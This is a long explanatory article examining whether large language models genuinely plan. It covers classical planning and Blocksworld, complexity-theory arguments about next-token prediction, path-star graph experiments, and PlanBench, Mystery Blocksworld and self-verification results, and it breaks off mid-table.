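# Do large language models genuinely plan? Evidence from planning benchmarks and agent tasks

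## What planning is, and what it would mean for a language model to do it

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means finding a sequence of actions that turns a given starting situation into one that meets a stated goal. Researchers have written programs for it since the 1960s. Large language models, by contrast, are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, and they now answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on computers. When asked for a plan, they produce something that looks like one, but researchers have disputed for several years whether they are planning or only imitating the plans in their training text. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on toy block-stacking and delivery problems and concluded that it could not plan on its own. *Frontier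 Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gave newer models much harder problems of the same sort, and the best of them beat the planning programs that had won the field's last international competition.

That disagreement is partly about what changed between the two sets of models and partly about what "plan" means. The evidence won't make sense until we clarify that meaning.

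### States, actions and goals

A state is a complete list of the facts that hold at one moment; any fact not on the list counts as false. An action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold for the action to be possible, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A goal is a condition on states that usually specifies only some of the facts. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state where the goal holds, with each action's preconditions met when it is performed.

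This is classical planning, the simplest version of the problem. The planner knows the starting state exactly, every action has one certain outcome, and nobody else is acting. In real projects, all three assumptions tend to be false.

The standard toy example is Blocksworld. Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Blocks World*, call it by far the most frequently used example in the planning literature. They concede that it has little practical significance, but it is clear and simple. It consists of a table, some blocks, and a hand that can hold one block at a time. A block is "clear" if nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it. The version that Valmeekam and colleagues used has four actions: pick up a clear block from the table, put a held block down on the table, unstack a clear block from another block, and stack a held block on a clear one.

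In a problem with three blocks, C sits on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The obvious approach is to achieve one of these two parts and then the other.

The hand has to undo whichever goal it achieves first in order to achieve the other. To put A on B first, it moves C from A to the table and then puts A on B. B now has to go on C, but B is underneath A, so the hand has to take A off again. Putting B on C first takes only one move, because both blocks are clear. But A is then at the bottom of a pile, under C and B, and getting it out means taking B off C.

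Planning researchers call this the Sussman anomaly. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, credit the puzzle to Allen Brown and its fame to Gerald Sussman. Many planning programs of the early 1970s could not solve it, because they produced a complete plan for one subgoal followed by a complete plan for the other. The solution has to interleave the two, starting with a step towards A on B (clearing A), then finishing B on C, then going back to A:

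| Step | Action | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | C in the hand, A and B on the table |
| 2 | put down C | all three blocks on the table |
| 3 | pick up B | B in the hand, A and C on the table |
| 4 | stack B on C | B on C, A on the table |
| 5 | pick up A | A in the hand, B on C |
| 6 | stack A on B | A on B on C |

A planner that puts A on B first can still reach the goal by taking A off again, putting B on C, and putting A back on B. This plan is valid, but four of its ten actions are unnecessary.

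This small example isolates the skill in dispute. Valmeekam and colleagues split planning into two parts: knowing what actions exist and what they do, and putting the right ones in an order where they don't interfere with each other. They granted that language models are good at the first, having learned a great deal about actions from the web, but doubted their ability to do the second. Many of the impressive plans people had reported, for weddings or for dinner, either required little of the second skill or were judged very leniently.

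### Writing a planning task down

Planning programs read tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, a notation that researchers developed mainly so that competing planners could run on the same problems. A PDDL task has two parts. The domain file lists the kinds of facts there can be and the permitted actions; the task file lists the particular objects, the starting facts and the goal. Here is the action that opens the plan above:

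```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (clear ?x) (on ?x ?y))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (handempty)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (on ?x ?y))))
```

To unstack x from y, the hand must be empty, x must be clear, and x must be on y. Afterwards, y is clear, the hand holds x, and the three facts marked "not" are no longer true.

Nothing here defines a hand or a block for the program. According to the Australian National University's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, names such as `clear` have no intrinsic meaning. The meaning of `clear` comes only from its role in the actions and the starting facts, so everything can be renamed without changing the logic. Valmeekam and colleagues renamed `unstack` to "feast", `clear` to "province" and `handempty` to "harmony". A classical planner, a conventional search program with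 no language model in it, does just as well on the renamed task, but a reader who relies on the meanings of the words loses that help.

### Any plan or the best plan

Satisficing planning accepts any valid plan, while optimal planning requires the best one by a measure such as length. In Blocksworld, optimal planning is much harder. Finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method stays fast on every large case. Finding some plan is easy, because a planner can put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up. Gupta and Nau point out that this takes at most two moves per block, where a move is one lift and one placement, and it works on any Blocksworld task that has a solution. Special-purpose programs do better still. Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, reported handling ten thousand blocks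 in a second, with plans averaging well under twice the shortest length.

Language models can also use the method of moving every block to the table and then rebuilding the stacks. Corrêa and colleagues often found it in the reasoning that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote out on Blocksworld tasks.

This should temper what anyone concludes from a correct Blocksworld plan. Whoever knows the recipe has almost nothing left to search for. What remains is bookkeeping, and the bookkeeping can be severe: a hundred blocks may need two hundred moves, which is four hundred actions in the version above, and one mistake about which block is clear can invalidate the lot. Success on long tasks therefore shows accurate tracking of a changing situation more than it shows clever choice between alternatives. (Other planning domains have no such easy recipe, and tests that include them can show more.)

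A planner is sound if every plan it outputs is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Language models are neither, as Corrêa and colleagues state. Unsoundness is easy to fix with an external verifier, a program that steps through a proposed plan, checks every precondition, and rejects the plan if any check fails. But a verifier can't supply a plan that the model never found. How much that matters depends on the use. Chen, Zenn and colleagues, in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), had language models write planning programs and found that soundness was important to performance, while completeness was not always necessary.

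### How a language model produces a plan

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. There is no separate stage for making a plan, but producing one token at a time doesn't determine what the network computes on the way to each token, just as people speak one word at a time and sometimes know how the sentence will end. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes the natural presumption that such a system improvises without foresight.

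Chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. It helps because the model reads its own earlier words when it produces each new token, so it can use intermediate results it has already written. Valmeekam and colleagues tested a strict form of it on GPT-4. They gave the model a worked example that listed, for each action, the state before it, why the action was possible and the state after it, and they required the model to answer in the same format.

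Reasoning models take chain of thought further. In early work, researchers got it by asking for it in the prompt, but since late 2024 developers have trained models to produce it at length, largely by reinforcement learning. Roughly, the model attempts many problems, and training rewards the attempts that reach a correct answer, which makes similar reasoning more likely. The tokens that make up this reasoning are called reasoning tokens, and on some single tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro reached its limit of 65,536. With that much room, a model can write down a possible action, find that a precondition fails, and go back to try another. It still predicts one token at a time, but its text can now contain a search, so "it only predicts the next token" is a much less informative description than it used to be.

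An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model outputs an action, such as a command to run or an edit to a file, and software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads before choosing its next action. An agent repairing a program can run the tests, read the error and change its approach, so it does not need to foresee everything at the outset. But it has to notice when something has gone wrong, and some actions cannot be undone.

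The harness is the software around the agent: the tools it can call, the notes it can keep, the instructions it starts from, and the rules for when it stops. If the harness breaks a project into stages and checks each one, some of the credit for the planning belongs to whoever wrote the harness. Valmeekam and colleagues raised the same worry about users. A user who keeps pointing out flaws until the model's plan works may be the one planning, much as the horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his questioner's cues.

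### Four things "genuinely plans" can mean

Two people can accept every experimental result on this subject and still disagree about whether language models plan, because they mean different things by the word. It has at least four meanings, and a system can satisfy one and fail another. For example, a classical planner can produce thousands of valid plans, but only after someone has written down the rules of its world.

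In the plainest sense, a language model plans if it produces valid plans for new tasks. Controlled experiments can test this directly, provided that the tasks really are new and a verifier checks the plans. Newness is harder to ensure, because the answers to a published benchmark such as PlanBench can end up in training text. For that reason, Corrêa and colleagues generated new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains. Such tests measure only the model's output. That is enough if planning simply means the ability to produce plans that work, which is a respectable position and the standard by which engineers judge other planners.

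Sceptics usually also want the model to succeed when the familiar words are gone. To test this, researchers use obfuscation, replacing the meaningful names in a task with misleading words or random strings and comparing the scores with those on the original tasks. A large drop suggests that the model was relying on associations between words. A small drop is good evidence against that, but it isn't conclusive, because renaming leaves the structure of a task unchanged. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised some well-known domains from their structure even when every name was scrambled. A large drop doesn't prove that no planning took place either, since meaningful names help any reasoner.

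A third meaning concerns what happens inside the network. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses the term latent planning only when a model has an internal representation of a later word or concept that causes it both to produce that word and to write a lead-in that fits. The paper's simplest example is a sentence about someone who handles financial records. If "accountant" is already active inside the model and causes it to write "an" instead of "a", then a later goal has shaped an earlier step.

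Evidence of planning has to come from intervention, because a future word can be present in the network's activity without the model planning for it. Hanna and Ameisen describe a model that always prints the even numbers in order. An observer could probably read several upcoming numbers from its internals, but nobody would call that planning. Nainani and colleagues suppress the representation of the future word at an early point and let the model continue writing. They count it as planning only if the next token changes, something between that token and the target word also changes, and the target word disappears. This is the most direct evidence available about mechanism, but it covers only a few words, sometimes a line of verse, and a model with no detectable latent plan might still follow one written in its chain of thought.

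The last meaning, and the one most people have in mind outside the research literature, is forming a plan in an open world, carrying it out, and revising it when events go against it. Its most demanding form is open-world strategic planning, where the rules, the other actors and even the measure of success are only partly known. No verifier can grade this, so the evidence comes from agents on timed tasks, long simulations such as running a pretend business, and records of real work. These results are harder to interpret than those from Blocksworld. The harness or human help may account for some of an agent's success, and an agent may also do well by reacting quickly without planning. A final score is therefore weaker evidence of planning than a record of the agent making a plan, meeting a problem that makes it unworkable, and choosing a better one.

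## Theoretical arguments about next-token prediction

Some sceptics think a language model can't plan, or at least can't learn to plan, because it writes one token at a time. They think we can know this without testing the model.

Predicting one token at a time does not in itself rule out planning. The probability of any text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. So a program that always assigned the right probabilities to an expert planner's next token would write the expert's plans. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, find this defence tempting but incomplete, because it assumes a perfect predictor. Real predictors make mistakes, have limited computation for each token, and know only what they learned in training. Each of these limits has led to an argument against planning in language models.

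### Compounding errors

The argument from mistakes is usually associated with Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. Bachmann and Nagarajan credit it to him and to older research on programs that learn by imitation. Suppose a model picks a wrong token with probability e at every step, and a single wrong token spoils the answer. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

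(1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 1%, that comes to 37% for 100 tokens. For 1,000 tokens it is 0.004%, or about one in 23,000.

The arithmetic is right, but the result is very sensitive to e, the error rate per token. The chance of a correct 1,000-token answer is 37% if e is 0.1%, and 90% if e is 0.01%. Reasoning models have since written valid plans of more than 1,000 steps, so either their error rates are tiny or the formula doesn't describe them.

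The formula requires the error rate to be the same at every step, given that everything so far is right. This is slightly different from requiring errors to be independent, the assumption people often object to. Variation between tasks badly violates this requirement. If a model never errs on nine tasks out of ten and gets 10% of the tokens wrong on the tenth, its average error rate is 1%, yet it completes 90% of its 1,000-token answers without a mistake. However, for a given average, concentrating the errors at a few hard tokens within each answer makes an error-free answer less likely. An error rate averaged over a lot of text therefore doesn't show how long a plan the model can manage on a particular task.

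The formula also assumes that errors are never corrected. If a checker rejects each wrong step and the model gets a second try, with the same 1% chance of error, the error rate per step falls to 0.01% and the 1,000-step answer succeeds about 90% of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that a model that is right 99% of the time at each step may well have learned a good plan but fail to carry it out, in which case software that verifies and backtracks could recover the plan. Reasoning models do some of this checking in the text they generate.

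How much checking helps depends on how many errors it catches. Catching nine in ten cuts a 1% error rate per step to about 0.1%, which leaves a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an uncorrected error. Self-checking is also less dependable than a verifier. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it unless they have outside information to check it against.

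For planning, the weakest assumption in LeCun's argument is that only one answer is right. The formula (1 − e)ⁿ gives the chance of reproducing one particular text token for token, but most planning tasks have many valid plans. In Blocksworld, no legal move makes the goal unreachable, because the hand can always put every block back on the table and start again. A misplaced block only adds a few actions, as it did in the ten-action solution to the Sussman anomaly. However, a strict verifier will reject the whole plan if it contains an illegal move. LeCun's argument applies much better to tasks with irreversible moves, such as burning the last of the fuel or deleting the only copy of a file.

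The argument is still right that, with a fixed error rate e and no correction, reliability collapses as tasks get longer. The same formula also serves as a simple model of how agents fail on long tasks. But researchers have to measure e and the rate of correction, because the formula doesn't determine them.

### What a transformer can compute in one step

The argument from computation has a stronger mathematical basis. Almost all large language models are transformers, networks that pass every token through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on information from earlier ones, and all positions do this in parallel. A longer input gives the layers more information but doesn't add layers, so the number of sequential reasoning steps is the same for easy and hard questions. Planning problems can need any number of such steps, so a fixed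 number can't be enough for all of them.

This is essentially correct for a model that has to answer immediately. Theorists compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The relevant class, TC⁰, contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using "and", "or", "not" and majority gates, where the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. These problems include multiplication and sorting. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a transformer with realistic numerical precision and no intermediate tokens can't solve problems outside TC⁰.

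Problems that require long chains of dependent steps seem to lie outside TC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives the example of deciding whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links. If the points are states and the links are actions, this is the basic question of planning. No fixed transformer can answer it for networks of every size without writing intermediate steps, provided that TC⁰ is smaller than the class this problem belongs to. Most theorists believe it is, but nobody has proved it.

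All of this changes once the model can write something down before it answers. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much it gains from different amounts of writing, and later results that Kolaitis and Sengupta survey cover the case with no limit:

| Intermediate tokens, for an input of length n | What a transformer can then compute |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | hardly anything more; route-finding is still out of reach |
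| in proportion to n | any process with a fixed number of internal states |
| in proportion to n² | whether a route connects two points |
| any fixed power of n | exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |
| no limit | anything a computer can compute |

In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes a token that records which symbol the machine wrote and which way it moved. These tokens serve as the transformer's memory in place of a tape. To recover the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the recorded moves to find that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads off what the machine wrote.

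These constructions need some idealisation. Merrill and Sabharwal assume a simplified form of attention and a small change to how the network rescales its numbers. More recent work, also covered in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, obtains the result for the unlimited case with the ordinary attention that commercial models use.

Each token gets a fixed number of layers, which matters a great deal if a model can't write as many tokens as the problem needs, but hardly matters if it can. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) cites a lower bound for one idealised kind of transformer. To decide whether one point can reach another in a network without loops, the length of its reasoning must grow at least in proportion to the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points. An experiment that asks for the answer alone tests a much weaker system than one that lets the same model reason first.

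*Reasoning about Reasoning* cites a finding that longer chains of thought are associated with lower accuracy on mathematical and scientific questions. This may be because harder questions lead models to write longer answers.

### Planning is hard for every planner

A more ambitious version of the argument from computation starts from the difficulty of planning itself. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied a simple planning language of the kind that PDDL grew out of and proved that deciding whether a task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in it. The result holds even if every action has only two preconditions and two effects.

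Planning is much harder than finding a route through a network because of how the problem is given. A route-finding algorithm receives the whole network as input, while a planner receives a short description of the actions, from which it would have to build the network. That network can be enormous. Ten blocks on a table can stand in 58,941,091 different arrangements. Bylander's method for showing that planning needs only modest memory illustrates the trade-off between memory and time. To find out whether one state can lead to another within N steps, it tries every possible state as a halfway point, then repeats the check on each half. This needs little memory but takes far too long to be practical.

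Sometimes even the shortest plan is too long to write down. Gupta and Nau describe a version of Blocksworld, with blocks of different sizes and limited table space, in which the length of the shortest plan can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

A transformer whose reasoning length is polynomial in the input length can solve exactly the problems in P. Planning is PSPACE-complete in general, so if PSPACE is larger than P, which is unproved but widely believed, no such transformer can solve every planning task. The same limit applies to any planner that has to finish in polynomial time, and Bylander is explicit that his results don't depend on the kind of planner used. Classical planners work in practice because many of the tasks people give them are far from the worst case, and on bad cases they run out of time or memory. PSPACE-completeness therefore doesn't show that language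 models don't plan, because the same argument would apply to classical planners and people.

In practice, a classical planner can keep searching for as long as its computer has time and memory, while a model can write only a limited number of tokens. This is a serious handicap on big search problems. An agent that can write and run programs can get round the limit by using a program to do the search, although sceptics may then credit the program rather than the model.

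None of this explains why language models failed on ordinary Blocksworld, where the unstack-and-rebuild recipe always works. Bylander gives a slightly modified Blocksworld as an example of an easy special case. Tracking the blocks doesn't look like an obstacle either. A model only has to look back to the last action that moved a block to find out where it is, and attention is good at looking things up in earlier text. When GPT-4 got these tasks wrong, the cause must have been something about that model or its training.

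Finding the shortest Blocksworld plan is harder. Gupta and Nau showed that the difficulty comes from what they call deadlocks, not from the kind of interference found in the Sussman anomaly, which a simple rule solves in the fewest possible moves. Suppose A sits on C and D sits on E, and the goal is to have A on E and D on C. Each block is in the other's way, so one of them has to be moved to the table first. The choice is easy with a single deadlock, but when many overlap, one move may break several of them, and finding the best set of moves is NP-hard.

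NP-hardness doesn't mean that the best method must take exponential time or that a typical case is hard. Gupta and Nau also give a fast method whose plans are never more than twice the shortest length. So if a model fails to find the shortest plan for twelve blocks, NP-hardness is a poor explanation.

### The shortcut in the path-star graph

The results on computation show only that suitable network weights exist, and training still has to find them. Bachmann and Nagarajan think next-token prediction fails at this step, and they built a very small planning problem to demonstrate it.

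In a path-star graph, several separate paths lead from a central starting point, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The model gets the links in random order, then the start and the goal, and has to write out the path between them. For example, if the links are 8→25, 7→12, 3→44, 31→8, 12→3 and 7→31, the start is 7 and the goal is 25, then the answer is 7, 31, 8, 25.

The problem is trivial when worked backwards from the end, 25, although from the start it seems to require exploring both paths. The only link into 25 comes from 8, the only link into 8 comes from 31, and the link into 31 comes from 7. A model could trace the path backwards internally and then write it out forwards.

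Training gets in the way of learning this. In the usual method, called teacher forcing, the model predicts each token of the answer with all the earlier correct tokens in front of it:

| Correct answer so far | Next token | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 31 | trace the path back from the goal |
| 7, 31 | 8 | find the link that starts at 31 |
| 7, 31, 8 | 25 | find the link that starts at 8 |

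Only the first choice needs foresight. The model can predict every later token with a simple look-up that ignores the goal, and it quickly learns this shortcut. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat.

Once the model has learned the cheat, it learns nothing more from the later tokens. If it had to work them out from the goal, each would help it learn one stage of tracing the path backwards. Instead, it has to learn the whole procedure from the first choice alone, where a procedure with four stages right and one wrong does no better than a guess. Under some further assumptions, Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that learning from the first choice alone takes time exponential in the number of stages.

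The experiments came out as predicted. The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch, a larger pretrained one (GPT-2 Large) and a Mamba network, which isn't a transformer, on up to 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did about as well as picking a path at random, which is right half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. When the researchers forced a random first step, the models followed that path to its end almost every time, wherever it led.

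The researchers then changed the training so that the models had to write the path in reverse, from goal to start. Even the models trained from scratch solved this version, so the networks could learn the right procedure. In another variant, "teacherless" training, the researchers replaced the correct answer in the model's input with dummy tokens, which makes the cheat impossible. This was usually too hard for the models to learn, but it worked on some of the easier graphs. There, the model learned the later tokens before the earlier ones, as one would expect if it was working back from the goal. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) treats the mixed results of teacherless training as further evidence that teacher forcing is to blame.

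This is a much better argument than the one from compounding errors, because the model's very first decision is bad and careful execution afterwards can't fix it. The experiments don't show how often the same thing happens in ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on novels might learn to resolve conflicts without learning to set them up in advance, but they admit that this would be hard to test.

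### Joining up known routes

In the path-star experiments, each prompt contains a different graph. *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) instead studies a single fixed graph that the model has to learn from example paths. This is closer to asking a model about a world it knows only from its training text.

Their theory begins with a simple procedure for choosing the next point on a path: pick one that has a direct link from the current point and from which the target is reachable. They proved that a single-layer transformer can do this if its weights store a table of direct links and a table of which points can reach which. They then analysed training and found that the model learns the direct links that appear in the examples, but records a point as able to reach a target only if some example with that target passes through the point.

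*Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that fails to combine paths it has seen in training. If the training examples include paths from A to B and from B to C, but none from A to C, the model fails to infer that A can reach C. The paper reports that accuracy in the ALPINE experiments was over 90% where the examples covered the route more or less directly and about 60% where the model had to join pieces of different examples. Adding layers didn't remove the gap.

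Wang and colleagues trace this to the training objective. A model minimises its training loss by matching how often each next step occurs in the examples. Assigning any probability to a valid step that never occurs there would increase the loss, so training in this setting penalises the inference that a planner needs to make.

Two features of the setting limit this result. First, the models could not reason in writing, and Wang and colleagues leave chain of thought and backtracking to future work. A model that can write "A reaches B, and B reaches C" puts both facts into its context, where it can combine them. Second, the training data contained only paths. Wang and colleagues expect more varied examples, covering more of the possible connections, to help.

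### Training models to look further ahead

If next-token prediction limits planning, a different training objective might help. Zhong and colleagues analysed multi-token prediction, in which the model learns to predict several future tokens at once. When the model has to predict two steps ahead, an error about the second step also adjusts what it has learned about the first. If K links to L, and the training examples show that L can reach the target, training also strengthens the connection between K and the target. The model may also learn a few links that don't exist. In experiments on artificial graphs and on Blocksworld, multi-token prediction with two further modifications improved path-finding. Meta and DeepSeek have already used multi-token prediction in training, so even the first stage of training for some large models isn't purely next-token prediction.

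In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) use latent lookahead, which lets the network run several steps ahead internally before it outputs a token. The network feeds its internal states back in as extra inputs, and training pushes each state to predict a token further along in the correct answer. Later states can revise earlier ones. In their example, a small Sudoku, the first empty cell could hold a 1 or a 3, but a cell further on can only hold a 3, so the first must be a 1.

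A two-layer transformer with lookahead training got 35.5% of full-sized Sudoku puzzles right, compared with 12.5% with ordinary training. On 4×4 puzzles, the scores were 93.5% and 78%. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain. Adding dummy tokens, which gave the model more computation but no lookahead training, left the full-sized score at 12.5%, and a 32-layer network with ordinary training reached only 80% on the 4×4 puzzles. Maze scores improved much less, from 18.5% to 21.5%.

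These were tiny networks, each trained from scratch on one kind of puzzle. When Noci and colleagues tried the method on existing language models with up to a billion parameters, the results on mathematics and logic were mixed and on the whole no better than ordinary training. The models seemed to have trouble learning the behavior after their initial training. The method is a promising fix for the path-star problem, but there isn't yet enough evidence to treat it as a general one.

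Reasoning models can avoid this failure in a different way. The reversed path-star task was easy because each token followed directly from the last. A model that can write the path backwards in its reasoning before answering gets the same benefit. Reinforcement learning also removes the correct beginning that made the cheat possible, because the model continues from its own tokens. But the model must sometimes succeed for there to be anything to reward, so its ability before reinforcement learning matters. The path-star result provides little evidence about that ability in large pretrained models.

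### What the proofs leave open

If the standard conjectures of complexity theory hold, no transformer that answers immediately can correctly answer questions about routes in networks of every size, and no model, with or without chain of thought, can solve every planning task in polynomial time. Bachmann and Nagarajan also give a counterexample to the assumption that low training loss on examples of good plans will produce a planner.

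The theoretical limits on computation concern inputs that grow without bound while the network stays the same size, so they don't give the number of blocks at which a particular model will start to fail. Similarly, a proof that some transformer can run any algorithm doesn't show that any commercial model has learned to do so. Kolaitis and Sengupta call connecting the formal results to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for their field. Chen and colleagues list it as an open question whether any general theory could predict how reliable agents will be on long tasks.

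The theory helps identify which experiments are worth running. A good test of planning should compare the same model with and without room to reason, increase the length of the plan while keeping the rules fixed, and include tasks that require combining steps that did not appear together in the model's training data. It should also separate tasks where a wrong move causes a short delay from tasks where it ends the attempt. Early Blocksworld tests met only some of these criteria.

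## Tests on Blocksworld and its disguised versions, 2022 to 2024

The slogan that language models can't plan comes mostly from Blocksworld tests that Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University ran between 2022 and 2024. The newest model tested was o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, and later reasoning models solve much harder tasks. But people still quote the scores, and the argument about what they meant applies to planning tests in general.

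### How PlanBench works

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of about 26,250 prompts covering Blocksworld and Logistics, a domain in which trucks move packages within cities and planes move them between cities. Most of the later argument is about a fixed set of 600 Blocksworld tasks in the benchmark. Each task has three to five blocks and needs a plan of 2 to 16 actions.

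A one-shot prompt gives the rules of Blocksworld in plain English, then a solved example, then a new starting arrangement and a goal. A zero-shot prompt leaves out the example. The researchers also wrote versions of the prompts in PDDL.

Software marks the model's answer by matching each line to an action and passing the list to VAL, a standard program for checking plans. VAL accepts any valid plan, even one with unnecessary steps.

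In one published example, the red block is on the blue one, the yellow block is on the orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. Four actions are enough: take yellow off orange, put it down, pick up orange, and stack it on red. GPT-4's plan had six actions because it also took red off blue and put it on the table, but it still counted as correct.

### Mystery Blocksworld

Mystery Blocksworld has the same tasks and the same rules, but every action and every fact has a misleading name:

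| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| pick up | attack |
| put down | succumb |
| unstack | feast |
| stack | overcome |
| the block is clear | province |
| the block is on the table | planet |
| the hand is empty | harmony |
| the hand holds the block | pain |
| one block is on another | one object craves another |

The prompt still contains all the rules. For instance, the action "attack" requires that "harmony" be true and that "province" and "planet" be true of the object. The action makes these three facts false and makes "pain" true of the object.

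In this version of the example above, object a craves object b, object d craves object c, and the goal is for c to crave a. The solution is to feast d from c, succumb d, attack c, and overcome c from a. A second disguised version uses random strings of letters and digits for the names.

Valmeekam and colleagues trace the idea of disguising domains to Drew McDermott, who put disguised domains into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to test whether the competing programs were general. A program that relied on built-in knowledge of a familiar domain would lose its advantage when that domain was disguised.

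Kambhampati's group applied the same reasoning to language models. A system that plans from the rules should do equally well after renaming, but one that assembles its answer from similar text should do worse, because the web contains a lot of writing about stacking blocks and none about feasting one object from another. The group calls assembling answers this way approximate retrieval. On this view, a large drop in accuracy after renaming shows that even the correct answers on ordinary Blocksworld came from retrieval.

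### Scores before o1

GPT-3 solved 6 of the 600 ordinary tasks. The table gives the number solved by some of the later models, as reported by Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* ("LRM" stands for "large reasoning model"):

| Model | Blocksworld, one example | Blocksworld, no example | Mystery, one example | Mystery, no example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 206 | 210 | 26 | 1 |
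| GPT-4o | 170 | 213 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 289 | 356 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 346 | 329 | 19 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 284 | 376 | 21 | 5 |

As models improved, the score on ordinary tasks rose from 1% to a high of 62.6%, set by Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Scores on disguised tasks stayed below 5%, except when GPT-4 used the strict chain-of-thought format and solved 9%. That format made almost no difference on ordinary tasks.

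For comparison, Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 people one ordinary task each, and 39 of them (78%) found a valid plan. They also trained GPT-3 further on solved Blocksworld tasks from a set of 1,000, but it solved only about 20% of the test set.

Some smaller findings also looked like retrieval. GPT-4's successes weren't concentrated among tasks with short solutions, as one would expect them to be if it were searching. When the researchers replaced the worked example in the prompt with a different one, InstructGPT, an older model, failed many tasks it had previously solved. Llama 3.1 405B solved 92 more ordinary tasks without an example than with one, although the example was meant to help, so the scores depended on the prompt as well as on the model's ability.

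### "LLMs Can't Plan"

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) gave the group's general conclusion in a position paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They argued that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves. In their view, the models are enormous but unreliable stores of knowledge, good at suggesting ideas that something else has to verify.

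Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a model can't be reasoning properly because it takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is. The results on computation show that this is a serious limit only if the model has to answer at once. Kambhampati and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, where they say that asking for a chain of thought changes the question. In early 2024 the concession did little to weaken their argument, because chain of thought had barely improved these scores.

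They explained other researchers' reports of successful planning by repeating the group's earlier objection that the tests avoided the hard part, which is handling actions that interfere with each other. A more lenient marking of GPT-4's Blocksworld plans only partly supports this. Valmeekam and colleagues re-marked the plans while ignoring all preconditions and all the facts that actions make false, so no action could be illegal or undo another. More plans passed, which fits the group's explanation, but about 39% still failed. Under these rules, a plan can fail only by leaving out an action that some part of the goal requires, so in many cases GPT-4 had a more basic problem than putting the right actions in the wrong order.

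The position paper also argued that models can't improve by training on plans they have written and criticised themselves, because their criticism is unreliable. Kambhampati and colleagues thought that plans approved by an external checker would make much better training data. Developers later trained reasoning models in a broadly similar way, rewarding attempts that reached a correct answer.

### When models check their own answers

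In 2023, many researchers hoped that a model could fix its mistakes by criticising its own work, because checking an answer is usually easier than finding one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT-4 with 100 tasks of each of four kinds: ordinary Blocksworld, Mystery Blocksworld, the Game of 24 (combining four numbers by arithmetic to make 24) and graph colouring (colouring points so that linked ones differ).

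GPT-4 proposed an answer, and a separate prompt asked GPT-4 to check it. If the check rejected the answer, GPT-4 tried again using its earlier attempts and the criticisms, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers compared this with the same loop, but with an exact checking program replacing GPT-4 as the checker. They also tried giving no feedback and repeating the original question until the program accepted an answer.

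| Task | Single attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Program replies "right" or "wrong" | Program points out the first error | Same question up to 15 times, program checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

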